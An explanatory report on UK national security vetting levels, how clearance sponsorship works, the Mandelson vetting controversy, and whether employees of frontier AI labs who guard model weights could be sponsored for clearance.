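# Government sponsorship of UK security clearances for employees of private AI companies

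## UK security clearance levels and what each one permits

National security vetting (NSV) is the British government's process for checking people who will have access to classified or otherwise sensitive assets. Those who pass receive a clearance at one of several levels. *Vetting explained*, the government's introduction, links vetting to jobs with access to high-risk sites or to highly classified information or systems. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, is the main body that carries out the checks. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, each department decides which level its posts need. Individuals cannot apply on their own, because a registered sponsor must first confirm that the post requires a clearance.

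Most people who go through vetting work for the government, the armed forces or their contractors. The case for extending it to employees of private AI companies starts with the models those companies hold. Frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Training takes months on some of the world's largest computing clusters, but copying the weights takes only a file transfer. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware, where the lab cannot monitor it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A foreign state that stole the weights would therefore gain the model's capabilities without having to train it, and could also study it for weaknesses.

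The British clearance system could cover staff at several frontier labs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Whether employees in those offices can reach model weights depends on how each company controls access. Sir Ken McCallum, head of the Security Service (MI5), told technology start-ups in October 2026 to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors" (Koopman, 2026, *'Expect to be spied on'*). He was warning about technology firms in general, not about weights. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with expertise from the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

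### OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET

Clearance levels mostly follow the government's three tiers for classifying information. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) defines each tier by the damage a leak would do and the attackers likely to want the material. OFFICIAL covers most information the public sector produces, and compromise of this information would cause no more than moderate damage. SECRET is for very sensitive information whose compromise could threaten life, seriously damage the country's security, foreign relations or financial stability, or impede the investigation of serious and organised crime. TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive information that directly supports the national security of the UK or its allies and needs extremely high assurance of protection from every threat.

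The harm can be economic as well as military. Serious damage to British prosperity, through the country's commercial and financial interests, is one of the effects that point to SECRET, and long-term damage to the economy is one that points to TOP SECRET.

Officials plan for different attackers at each tier. At OFFICIAL, they accept that a determined foreign intelligence service might get through, and aim for "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection". At SECRET, they design defences against capable state actors and insiders. At TOP SECRET, they assume that advanced hostile states will prioritise the material and spend heavily over long periods to get it, combining human agents with technical attacks.

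The classification scheme is administrative and has no statute of its own. It covers information that people create, process, send or receive in their work for the government, and assets that others entrust to the government. On that wording, a company's commercial files do not become SECRET just because they are valuable or a foreign state would want them.

### The Baseline Personnel Security Standard

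People need only a Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check to access OFFICIAL information. BPSS is neither a clearance nor a form of NSV, though many people speak of "BPSS clearance", as does the Institute for Government in an overview that counts BPSS as the lowest level of vetting. Under the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024), the employer carries out the check and decides whether the person has passed, though it may outsource any part of this to a supplier, including the decision. UKSV takes no part, and the candidate needs no UKSV sponsor.

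The mistake matters for AI companies because a frontier lab with a government contract could truthfully report that everyone working on the contract had passed the BPSS, even if nobody had checked any of their names against MI5's records.

The BPSS check begins once a candidate has accepted a provisional offer. The employer verifies the candidate's identity and right to work in the UK, confirms at least three years of employment or study, and obtains a criminal record certificate showing any unspent convictions, which are those the candidate cannot yet legally withhold. The employer may make a formal offer only after completing these steps. If the candidate has passed a BPSS check before, the employer must repeat the identity and right-to-work checks but can run other checks after the person starts, normally within three months. If the employer cannot complete a check, or a check reveals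 something adverse, it must either manage the risk or not employ the person.

A person who has passed may use OFFICIAL information and assets needed for the job. International agreements can extend this to foreign material marked RESTRICTED. The person may also have "exceptional supervised access" to SECRET information, computer systems and sites if the organisation's security team authorises it in writing. Regular SECRET access requires national security vetting (NSV).

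The Cabinet Office also lists what the BPSS can never open:

- a role in which the person could gain a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, policy or project;
- material that another country or an international body has classified CONFIDENTIAL or above;
- restricted sites during a visit abroad, meaning government, military or industrial premises approved to hold classified material;
- anything marked TOP SECRET, and any SECRET material under a codeword, an extra marking that limits access to a named group;
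- for an overseas supplier or contractor, anything classified SECRET or above.

An engineer with only the BPSS could therefore, with written authorisation, attend a supervised meeting about a SECRET document, but could not join the team running the project it describes. The bar on overseas suppliers could particularly affect American labs if the parent company, rather than a British subsidiary, signed the contract.

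The BPSS is also required for every clearance from the Counter Terrorist Check upwards. The employer must finish the identity and right-to-work checks before anyone opens a vetting application. The employment history and criminal record checks can follow, but whoever decides the application must be assured that all four are complete before granting the clearance.

### The clearances

UKSV lists five main levels in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2020): the Accreditation Check, the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), Level 1B, the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). The Accreditation Check is for aviation, mainly for people who need an airport or air-crew pass for unescorted access to the restricted areas of UK airports. SC and DV also have enhanced forms for a limited set of posts. The table is based on the guidance on levels, *National security vetting*. In its last column, FSC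 stands for Facility Security Clearance, the approval of a company site to hold assets classified SECRET or above.

| Level | Posts it is for | Checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS (not a clearance) | Any access to government assets | Identity; right to work; employment history; unspent convictions | No period stated |
| CTC / Level 1B | Closeness to public figures at particular risk of terrorist attack; access to information or material of value to terrorists; unescorted access to certain military, civil, industrial or commercial sites at particular risk | BPSS; security questionnaire; department's or company's own records; spent and unspent convictions; MI5 records; interview if concerns remain or MI5 recommends one | Within 10 years; 5 for contractors without FSC |
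| SC | Long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET; knowledge giving a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, policy or project; careers that could not reasonably progress without SECRET access; some foreign or international classified material; positions able to do equal damage | All the CTC checks; credit and financial history; financial questionnaire if money concerns remain; interview in exceptional cases; possible checks on third parties named in the questionnaire | Within 10 years; 7 for contractors without FSC |
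| Enhanced SC (eSC) | Specific agreed posts, including those with SECRET codeword material, those with access to certain information systems, and some overseas posts with a significant espionage threat or little management oversight | The SC record checks; financial and internet questionnaires; full review of finances; detailed interview | No period stated |
| DV | Frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material; frequent and uncontrolled access to Category I nuclear material, the most sensitive class; some foreign or international classified material; positions able to do equal damage | The SC record checks; DV questionnaire; full review of finances; detailed interview; further enquiries, including interviews with referees | Within 7 years; the same for contractors without FSC if effective personnel security continues |
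| Enhanced DV (eDV) | A very small number of posts, by prior agreement with UKSV and the Cabinet Office | DV questionnaire with added questions on family and travel; criminal, MI5 and credit records; financial investigation; interviews with the applicant, a supervisor and a referee | No period stated |

CTC differs slightly from the other levels because it concerns terrorism rather than access to classified material. A CTC holder may walk unescorted around a site that terrorists might attack, but has no more access to SECRET papers than someone with only the BPSS. The checks therefore cover criminal and MI5 records but not the applicant's credit history, which is first checked at SC.

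Level 1B and CTC cover the same posts and have the same checks and review periods. UKSV introduced Level 1B on 31 October 2022 as part of a plan to reform the levels, and at first told applicants it would eventually replace CTC. GovDiff's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024) records that UKSV deleted that statement in July 2024. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* reports that the Cabinet Office had given up the larger reform, which the departments and agencies paying for vetting thought they could not afford. This is a likely reason for the deletion. Both names therefore remain in use for what is in practice one level.

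The government describes the threshold for SC in two slightly different ways. The Cabinet Office's classification policy requires SC where access to SECRET is "regular or uncontrolled", while the levels guidance says the access must be long-term, frequent *and* uncontrolled. An employee who reads SECRET papers every week, always in a supervised room, needs SC under the first wording but may not under the second. The BPSS policy supports the first reading, since it treats supervised access as an exception and requires NSV for any regular access. The two documents differ in the same way on TOP SECRET access, which is "regular or uncontrolled" in the classification policy and "frequent and uncontrolled" in the levels guidance.

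SC and DV cover people whose posts give them access to classified papers, and also people who could do the same degree of damage without holding such a post. The second criterion is most relevant to the staff of frontier labs.

Enhanced SC (eSC) sits between the two main levels. It permits regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET and occasional, controlled access to TOP SECRET, which is not much more than ordinary SC permits. It provides more assurance because applicants always have a detailed interview and a full review of their assets, debts, income and spending, including finances shared with a spouse or partner, whereas an ordinary SC applicant may never meet a vetting officer. eSC is available only for roles already agreed, so an employer cannot request it simply as a more thorough SC.

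DV is much more intrusive. According to UKSV's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the interview is usually held by video call and lasts about three hours. It covers family background, past drug use, money, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies. Applicants may have to produce three months of bank and credit card statements and details of every loan. The officer is looking for anything that could expose the applicant to bribery or blackmail, and UKSV says its officers make no moral judgements. UKSV also interviews the applicant's referees. When a DV comes up for renewal, UKSV repeats the mandatory checks but may leave out the referee interview.

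At every level, the assessor weighs favourable and unfavourable information together against the security needs of the role, rather than applying a pass mark. The assessor also considers how open the applicant has been about any problems. UKSV warns that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability.

### Review periods and the years between

The periods in the table are upper limits. The risk owner (whoever is accountable for the post's risk) can review a clearance earlier, and can issue shorter clearances to a whole category of people who have less day-to-day supervision, such as subcontractors.

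SC and CTC must be reviewed sooner at companies without an approved site. If a frontier lab took on classified work without an FSC, its employees' SC would be reviewed within seven years and their CTC within five, even though CTC is the lower clearance. With an FSC, the lab would have ten years for each. DV can go seven years before review in either case, provided that effective personnel security measures continue throughout.

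A person's circumstances can change over ten years, so the system also relies on aftercare, the continuing checks and reports on a person after clearance. On its page for existing clearance holders, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, UKSV tells everyone with a CTC or above to report changes such as a divorce, a new person in the household or a change in their finances. Holders of eSC, DV and eDV must also complete a security appraisal form every year, which includes a section for their line manager, supervisor or security controller. Some departments ask the same of certain SC holders.

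### Changes since September 2024

UKSV last revised the levels guidance on 23 September 2024, and that version was still in force in April 2026. It seems to have been still current at the end of that summer, because on 28 August the MP Mike Wood cited the September 2024 companion pack for DV applicants in a written question, *Lord Mandelson* (UK Parliament, 2026). The current version of the BPSS, 7.0, dates from 28 June 2024, the last update listed in the history of *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2014).

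The vetting system may change. After controversy over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, whom the government had appointed ambassador to the United States, the Prime Minister commissioned a short review, chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, of the lessons for the whole system. The government announced the review to Parliament on 20 April 2026, and *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) sets out its remit. In an answer of 28 May, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis promised that the government would publish a summary of the findings and recommendations.

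Six months later it had not done so. On 26 November, Dame Emily Thornberry, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the report's absence was "now becoming a real barrier to progress" (UK Parliament, *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers*, 2026). Until Fulford's recommendations appear, nobody outside government can tell whether they will change the clearance levels or only how departments use vetting results.

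### Need to know

A clearance at any level makes a person eligible to see classified material but does not entitle them to see any of it. The Cabinet Office requires officials to distribute information on the basis of "a genuine need-to-know", which means the recipient must have a legitimate need to use it. Officials are to balance this against a need to share, because withholding information from people who could act on it can also do harm. They must apply the need-to-know rule strictly to material from foreign partners.

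DV alone would not entitle a security engineer at a frontier lab to read a TOP SECRET assessment of foreign hacking groups, even if it would help protect the company's models. The government body holding the assessment would first have to decide that the engineer needed it. It would then need assurance that the lab had suitable physical, procedural and technical controls, since vetting covers only the person.

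## What a sponsor does and why nobody can apply without one

A sponsor confirms that the post needs a clearance, opens the application, and takes on duties for the cleared person afterwards. Under its guidance for sponsors, UKSV returns any application that has no sponsor or is sponsored incorrectly. An engineer at a frontier lab who expects to join a classified project next year therefore cannot save time by applying now without a sponsor.

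The word "sponsor" can mean an organisation or one of its employees. In the Cabinet Office's vetting policy statement, *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017), the sponsor is the organisation that requires the clearance. UKSV, however, registers individuals and gives each a sponsor ID that colleagues may not use. In practice, a department or company is the sponsor, and a member of its staff runs the account.

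UK Security Vetting's (UKSV) manual for the online vetting system, *How to use the NSVS Portal as a Sponsor*, lists the sponsor's duties. The sponsor identifies the need for vetting and the right level, verifies the applicant's identity, employment history and right to work, and helps the applicant through the process. The sponsor must also tell UKSV about anything of security interest in the current employer's personnel records. If a lab had disciplined an engineer for copying files to a personal drive, its sponsor would probably have to report it. Applicants cannot see the sponsor's part of the form, which should make it easier for an employer to be frank.

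### Other things called sponsorship

A company with a UKSV account may still be unable to sponsor anyone, because only two of the four account types let the user start an application. A "VSI User" can only look up whether a person holds a clearance, and a "Certificate Request Only" user can only ask for the certificates that some NATO and European Space Agency jobs require. Sponsors and Super Sponsors can both start applications. An ordinary Sponsor sees only the applications they started, while a Super Sponsor, now the standard type for new sponsors, can see and take over every case at the organisation or site.

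Companies also need a sponsor for their buildings. A contracting authority, the body that places a contract involving classified assets, sponsors a site for Facility Security Clearance (FSC). The people who will handle classified material there still need their own clearances.

Sponsorship has an unrelated meaning in immigration law. An employer with a Home Office licence can sponsor a foreign worker's visa, as many technology companies routinely do. The licence does not entitle the company to request clearances from UKSV, and a visa shows only that the person may work in the country. A researcher from abroad could need both kinds of sponsorship for the same job, from different organisations and based on different evidence.

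### How an application proceeds

Suppose that a department wants engineers at a frontier lab to work regularly with SECRET material. The application would go through these steps.

1. The department sets the requirement. It weighs the threats to the material, the weaknesses in how people will handle it and the damage a compromise would do, and then decides whether vetting is necessary and proportionate for the post. Here it would probably choose SC.

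2. Someone obtains a sponsor account. In a department, the would-be sponsor applies to the Departmental Security Authority (DSA), the office that controls access to vetting there. At a contractor with FSC, the first contact is the Site Security Controller, who manages security at the approved site. Either can refuse, but must give a reason. They check the registration form and pass it to UKSV, which does not accept forms directly from would-be sponsors and normally sets up the account within five working days.

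3. The employer carries out the BPSS, or at least the parts that must come before a vetting application.

4. The sponsor opens the case by creating an account for the applicant on the portal. The system automatically searches for an existing clearance or an application already under way. If it finds a suitable clearance, the sponsor may be able to take that over and avoid a new application. Otherwise, the sponsor and the applicant each complete their own part of the security questionnaire. The time limit varies between organisations, and the system cancels the application if either part is late.

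5. UKSV checks the forms for gaps and begins its enquiries, which may involve crime and security databases, credit reference agencies, referees and supervisors. It cancels the application if the applicant is under police investigation, and may pause it if the applicant is too ill to take part.

6. UKSV or the department decides whether to grant the clearance.

7. Aftercare begins, and continues until the clearance ends.

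The DSA or site controller approves the sponsor's account, and the sponsor then identifies each applicant's need for a clearance. The published guidance for sponsors does not mention a second official who approves every case, although departments may add one. The system therefore relies heavily on the sponsor's honesty about which posts need a clearance.

### Who makes the final decision

The Cabinet Office's 2017 policy formally reserves the decision on a clearance for the department or police force that requires it, and allows only departments, agencies, the armed forces and police forces to make vetting decisions. A company with the right status can sponsor an employee but therefore can't decide whether that employee passes, although it can make that decision for the BPSS.

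Practice has been less uniform, as the inquiries into Peter Mandelson's vetting revealed. Sir Keir Starmer (2026), in *2026 Statement on Security Vetting*, told the Commons as Prime Minister that UKSV's decision was binding for many departments, but that Foreign Office officials made their own final decisions on DV. Three days later, in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Catherine Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, said that the Foreign Office was a "make recommendation" department. Under a formal agreement, UKSV carried out the usual checks and made a recommendation, which the Foreign Office was free to reject. The Ministry of Defence did not have this status, and every department in which Little had worked had to accept UKSV's recommendation.

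According to Little, the arrangement dates from 2017, when the government began to centralise vetting and moved the service from the Ministry of Defence to the Cabinet Office. Almost every Foreign Office post requires developed vetting (DV), and she described the special status as a practical way to handle the volume.

The 2017 policy is hard to reconcile with a binding recommendation from UKSV. Most likely, departments still formally make the decision, but most have agreed in advance to follow UKSV's recommendations.

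Mandelson's case shows how the two stages worked when the department had a choice. In December 2024, Foreign Office security officials asked whether he needed DV, because they had assumed that a member of the House of Lords did not. A senior Cabinet Office security official replied that the decision was for the Foreign Office and advised it to seek DV. UKSV then vetted him and sent the Foreign Office a summary of about ten pages on 28 January 2025. According to the government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026), the form UKSV used has room for a vetting officer's brief assessment, followed by two sets of red, amber and green ratings.

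UKSV rated the case a "high concern" and recommended "clearance denied or withdrawn", but also called it "very borderline" and recommended robust risk management, according to a Foreign Office letter to MPs summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026). The Foreign Office granted the clearance the day after it received the case summary. Its director of security, Ian Collard, had not seen the summary, but his team had briefed him orally. Nobody took a formal note when he discussed the case with Sir Olly Robbins, then the department's most senior official.

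Robbins has denied that the Foreign Office overruled anyone. He told MPs that his department had followed the proper process by making its own assessment (Brecknell, *Robbins*, Civil Service World, 2026). The Institute for Government agrees that Foreign Office officials always had the final say, but criticises a system that let them use it in such a prominent case without political oversight.

There were other such cases. The Foreign Office had no comprehensive figures, but told MPs that it went against UKSV's recommendations "more than one a month", which it considered unusual but not exceptional. The letter does not give the outcomes of those cases, so it can't show whether the Foreign Office's judgement was any worse than UKSV's.

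A department should arguably be able to depart from UKSV's advice. In the Commons debate of 21 April (Parallel Parliament, *Peter Mandelson*, 2026), one MP argued that people come to the Foreign Office after long careers and with varied interests, and that the department normally settled borderline cases. The same could be true of AI researchers, many of whom have worked in several countries. A department that knows the post may also judge better than UKSV whether extra supervision would make the risk acceptable.

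The argument against it is that the department also wants the post filled. Collard felt pressure for a quick result because the Prime Minister's office was in regular contact with Robbins's office, although he did not think this had affected his professional judgement. A department that badly needed a particular engineer for an AI project could face similar pressure from its own ministers. The lack of records strengthens this objection, since a later reviewer cannot easily tell whether an exception was carefully considered or just convenient. Better records would make that easier to judge, but the department would still have a conflict of interest.

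Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, said he had suspended the power of the Foreign Office and a "small number" of other organisations to overrule UKSV, as reported in Rayo's *‘Unacceptable’ to overrule Mandelson vetting recommendation*. The suspension took effect on 17 April 2026, and the government then extended it to all departments until the end of the Fulford review, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB, Cabinet Secretary* (2026), a summary of a letter dated 8 May.

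The longer-term position is still open. The Foreign Affairs Committee made recommendations on vetting in its July report, *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States* (2026). In October the government declined to respond to them before Fulford reported, as the committee noted in *Mandelson report* (2026).

While the suspension lasts, a department that wants to work with a frontier lab cannot grant an engineer a clearance against UKSV's advice. It still decides whether the post needs clearance, and it remains responsible for the person afterwards. Dan Jarvis said in a written answer of 8 June, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026), that accountability for appointments and for managing vetting risks "remains with the relevant department".

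### Aftercare, transfer and lapse

Aftercare relies on reports from other people as well as from cleared people themselves. If doubts arise about someone's suitability, the sponsor's organisation files an aftercare incident report with UKSV. Local security officers write most of these reports, but UKSV asks anyone with doubts about a clearance holder to come forward. Colleagues at a lab could therefore report an engineer without going through the company's management.

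When someone with a clearance leaves their job, their sponsor must notify UKSV so that the clearance lapses. If the next job also requires vetting, the new organisation's sponsor can ask UKSV to transfer the clearance after checking that it is valid. The request includes the person's current and former nationalities, the date the clearance expires and the date the person left the old job. The receiving department or police force then decides whether to accept the clearance.

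The portal also lets two organisations share a clearance, for example when someone employed by one works under contract for the other, which could suit a lab employee on a long assignment to a department. If a DV is about to expire or is no longer necessary, a sponsor can extract the SC that underlies it and transfer that. A lab that hired a former intelligence analyst for an SC post might avoid a full new application this way, but only if it had a sponsor for the post. Without one, the analyst would start with no usable clearance, despite having already passed much more demanding checks.

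### The case for requiring a sponsor

Part of the case for requiring a sponsor is that a clearance belongs to a post. Assessors judge an applicant against the security needs of a particular role, so they could not reach a decision without one. The post also determines how far the enquiries go. Under the 2017 policy, checks of police and MI5 records may cover an applicant's partner, recent former partners, parents, partner's parents and housemates. It would be hard to justify searching these people's records because someone thought a clearance might improve their CV.

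Transfers complicate this argument, because if one department can accept a clearance that another granted for a different job, much of the assessment must be about the person. The government could in principle vet people against a typical SC post and let them look for work afterwards. Transfers affect the privacy argument less, because it depends on whether the state has any reason to make the enquiries, not on how widely the result applies.

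A sponsor also takes responsibility for the claim that a clearance is needed. Applicants are poor judges of this, since having a clearance makes them more employable. A sponsor is identifiable, has been through the DSA or site controller, and can lose the account. But a company might also exaggerate the needs of a post, either to make its staff more attractive to government customers or to get checks that it could not run itself. An official who knows the classified work can test such a claim, but would find it harder if the company wanted the clearance to protect its own property.

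The strongest reason for requiring a sponsor may be that clearance holders need monitoring after they are vetted. The Cabinet Office describes vetting as a "snapshot", and someone who later begins taking money from a foreign intelligence service will not report it. A manager or security officer may notice unexplained wealth, odd working hours or attempts to reach files outside the person's job. If someone held a clearance independently of any employer, nobody would be in a position to notice these signs or to tell UKSV when the clearance was no longer needed.

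These reasons justify having a sponsor, but they do not determine who it should be. A frontier lab would be well placed to notice a change in an engineer's behaviour, but would struggle to judge impartially whether the national interest required that engineer to have a clearance. The rules could give these two jobs to different bodies, and already partly do so when a department sets the requirement and a contractor's own sponsor opens the case.

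### The circularity objection

Companies new to government work often seem to need cleared staff to win a classified contract, and to need a classified contract before anyone will sponsor their staff. Established defence suppliers already have cleared staff, while a young AI company may have none, even if its engineers are better suited to the work.

The Cabinet Office states that people should not need an existing clearance to apply for posts or contracts that require vetting. The employer can start vetting after it has chosen someone, and may appoint that person conditionally while vetting is under way if a risk assessment supports it. The policy allows an exception for short-term posts that an organisation must fill urgently. A department that needed to test a new model quickly could rely on that exception, and would then favour companies that already had cleared staff.

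A company needs an interested customer before its staff can be cleared, but it does not need a signed contract. A contracting authority can sponsor individuals for talks before there is a contract. If it cannot explain its requirement without revealing SECRET information, it has its own reason to get the company's representatives cleared, whoever eventually wins the work. The Cabinet Office's *Obtaining personal information held by UKSV* (2020) is consistent with this. It describes the people on UKSV's files as applicants for "positions or contracts" for which a sponsor has identified a vetting requirement.

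That gives the government customer a good deal of power, because it chooses which companies to talk to and which of their employees it needs in the talks. A lab could have three people cleared for the negotiations and still have to wait for the rest of its team to be cleared after winning the contract.

Pre-contract sponsorship does not help a lab that wants clearances only to protect its own models. If no department plans to share classified material with the company or buy anything from it, there are no talks to justify sponsoring its employees. The lab would have to persuade the government that access to the model weights was itself a reason to vet them.

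## Whether access to model weights is a ground for clearance

A weight custodian is an employee who can copy, move or authorise the release of a model's weights. None of the published criteria for clearance mentions AI models, so the case for vetting custodians depends on a clause about people who could do serious damage without holding a classified post. The argument has three premises:

1. SC and DV also cover people outside classified posts who could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage" as people in them.
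2. A custodian who stole or leaked the weights of a frontier model could do damage of that degree.
3. A government department is responsible for the custodian's post, or can become responsible for it.

If all these premises hold, a department can require SC where an employee could do as much damage as someone with free access to SECRET material, and DV where the damage would match that from free access to TOP SECRET material. At present the argument fails for most lab employees, because no department is responsible for their posts. The other premises are still worth testing, because a government would need a good reason to take on that responsibility.

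### Whether the clause covers private assets

Read alone, the equal-damage clause is very broad. Its wording in *National security vetting* is not limited to government property, and the test is what people are in a position to do, however unlikely they are to do it. The word "indirectly" supports counting access to model weights, because if a custodian sold them, the buyer would carry out any attacks. The Institute for Government paraphrases the clause as covering roles that allow the same damage as direct access to classified material, which also doesn't specify who must own the thing at risk.

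Some of the other criteria, such as those for nuclear material under DV and commercial sites under CTC, also cover more than classified papers. The government therefore already vets some people because of what they can physically access.

The surrounding rules suggest a narrower reading. The BPSS, which must come before SC or DV, is for people with access to government assets. The guidance lists these people as civil servants, members of the armed forces, temporary staff in departments and government contractors. The 2018 edition of the Cabinet Office's vetting policy describes vetting as an "incremental" control that government bodies add to their minimum checks on people with that access. On this reading, the clause is for people who work close to classified material but don't need to read it. Its drafters probably had in mind someone like the administrator of a SECRET computer network,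 who could copy or destroy everything on it without opening a file. An engineer at a lab that does no government work would fall outside the clause.

The broad reading is also hard to limit. It would cover the engineers who run a large bank's payment system and the virologists at a private laboratory. Its defenders could reply that a department must still find vetting necessary and proportionate for each post, which would exclude most of these people. But that safeguard works only if some department has authority over the post.

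The clause most plausibly governs how much clearance a post needs once a department has a proper interest in it, not whether the department has that interest. It does not rule out privately owned weights. A department with a proper interest in a lab post could rely on the clause without having to classify the model first.

The lab's own security would also affect how far the clause applies. If the system required two people to approve every export of weights, fewer employees could cause the damage alone. The labs with the weakest controls would then have the best case for government vetting. They could lose that case by improving their controls, so a department would be wise to ask for better controls first.

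### How much damage a stolen model could do

The clearest public evidence concerns cyber attacks. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

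Two OpenAI models have now solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

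AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. The results are therefore more informative about a stolen model, whose safeguards a thief could also remove, than about the public product. The task was also easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A thief would need suitable hardware to run the model, but a foreign state or a rich criminal group could get that hardware and then run many attacks at once.

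British officials regard the wider threat as serious. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its response to the AISI result, warns that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". In NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's head predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

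However, attackers can get help from AI without stealing anything, by using an ordinary account or downloading an open model. Premise 2 therefore depends on the extra damage that a theft would make possible. For China this may be modest. One source told Reuters in December that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, so a theft might save Chinese developers about three months. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy suggests that three months can still matter. A country with no frontier lab of its own would gain more.

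A stolen model becomes less dangerous as freely available models catch up with it. But the employees who guard its weights go on to guard the next model's, so their post could remain sensitive for years even if no single set of weights did.

Sceptics can also point out that the predicted wave of attacks had not arrived by the autumn. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Models from several labs had broken into real systems during security tests that summer, but mostly by basic means that ordinary good practice can prevent, such as reusing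 exposed passwords and keys. This evidence is reassuring about the AI available to most attackers up to then, but less so about an unrestricted copy of a newer model.

At least one government has already treated a commercial model as a national security matter. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the Trump administration restricted the export of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost access as a result. The restriction is evidence of how officials saw the risk, but not of the damage. It also shows that a government can control where a model goes without vetting the people who guard it.

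Theft of the strongest current models' weights could plausibly cause enough damage to reach the SECRET threshold. This would be true even if the weights were stolen from an American company, provided the thief used the model against British networks. The TOP SECRET threshold is harder to meet. The standard examples include widespread loss of life, and success against a simulated company network falls far short of that. On public evidence, a department could defend SC for custodians more easily than DV, although it might hold classified evidence of worse risks.

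### Why most private posts have no department

Under *National security vetting*, the requirement for a clearance at any level comes from "the departmental authority responsible for the post which the individual will assume". For a civil servant, this is the employing department, and for a contractor on classified work, it is normally the department that needs the work done. If a custodian works at a lab with no government contract, only the lab, which is not a department, is responsible for the post. Premise 3 is therefore false for that person under the present rules, however dangerous the model is.

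A department can become responsible for sponsoring clearances by giving the company classified work. *Clearance and classification*, the government's guidance for the space industry, says that sponsorship for higher classifications comes through "a contractual relationship", often with a Security Aspects Letter, which sets out the classified parts of a contract.

The trade association ADS, which represents aerospace, defence, security and space companies, helps some of its members obtain clearances. Its *Government Security & Vetting Services* lists the main reasons for needing one: a contract that requires it, access to government or police sites, access to their classified material, and a letter or email from an official confirming the requirement. ADS asks for evidence, and adds that there are many other reasons. But each reason it names involves a public body with work, a site or information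 to protect, and none is the protection of a company's own product.

The letter from an official looks like a lab's best route to sponsorship, because ADS does not say that the letter must be backed by a contract. An official who thought a model's weights were vital to national security could try writing one. The official's department would still have to show that it was responsible for the post, and merely asserting that responsibility in a letter cannot create it. This reading of the rules is possible, but a reviewer could reasonably reject it.

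Government testing does not make a department responsible for posts inside a lab either. Even when AISI evaluates a lab's models, the people who look after the weights still work for the lab. In October 2026 the government announced protections against AI risks in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The main measures were wider use of AI in cyber defence, possible new reporting of serious AI incidents, preparation for incidents involving autonomous agents, and more model evaluations. None of these would give a department that responsibility.

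The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in the same announcement to legislate "wherever necessary". But by 8 December ministers had ruled out a new AI law for now, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Encryption warning* (2026).

The government might not need a new law if a lab agreed to cooperate. The clearance criteria are government guidance, so the Cabinet Office could amend them to name a department responsible for certain custodian posts. Forcing an unwilling lab to keep uncleared employees away from its own property would probably require legislation.

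### Whether a Counter Terrorist Check would fit better

One of the criteria for CTC could cover access to model weights. It applies to posts that give access to "information or material assessed to be of value to terrorists", and the wording does not require the material to be classified or to belong to the government. An unrestricted model that can break into company networks could be of value to terrorists if they had or could rent the hardware to run it. However, somebody must make that assessment, and the guidance does not specify who.

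Even so, CTC would be a poor way to control access to weights. ADS describes it as "not designed to manage access to sensitive information", and by itself it gives no access to classified material. The most likely thief of a frontier model is a foreign intelligence service, which might recruit an indebted employee with access to the weights, and CTC does not include a check of credit history. It does include a search of MI5 records, which a company cannot make itself and which might identify an employee MI5 already knew about.

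CTC could suit a lab better as a way to protect a building. If officials judged a particular data centre to be at special risk of terrorist attack, the criterion on unescorted access could cover technicians and cleaners as well as custodians. It would apply because of the risk to the site, so it would not cover employees who could download the weights from elsewhere.

In any case, CTC does not avoid the problem with premise 3. A department must be responsible for the post at this level too.

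### Weights trained only on company data

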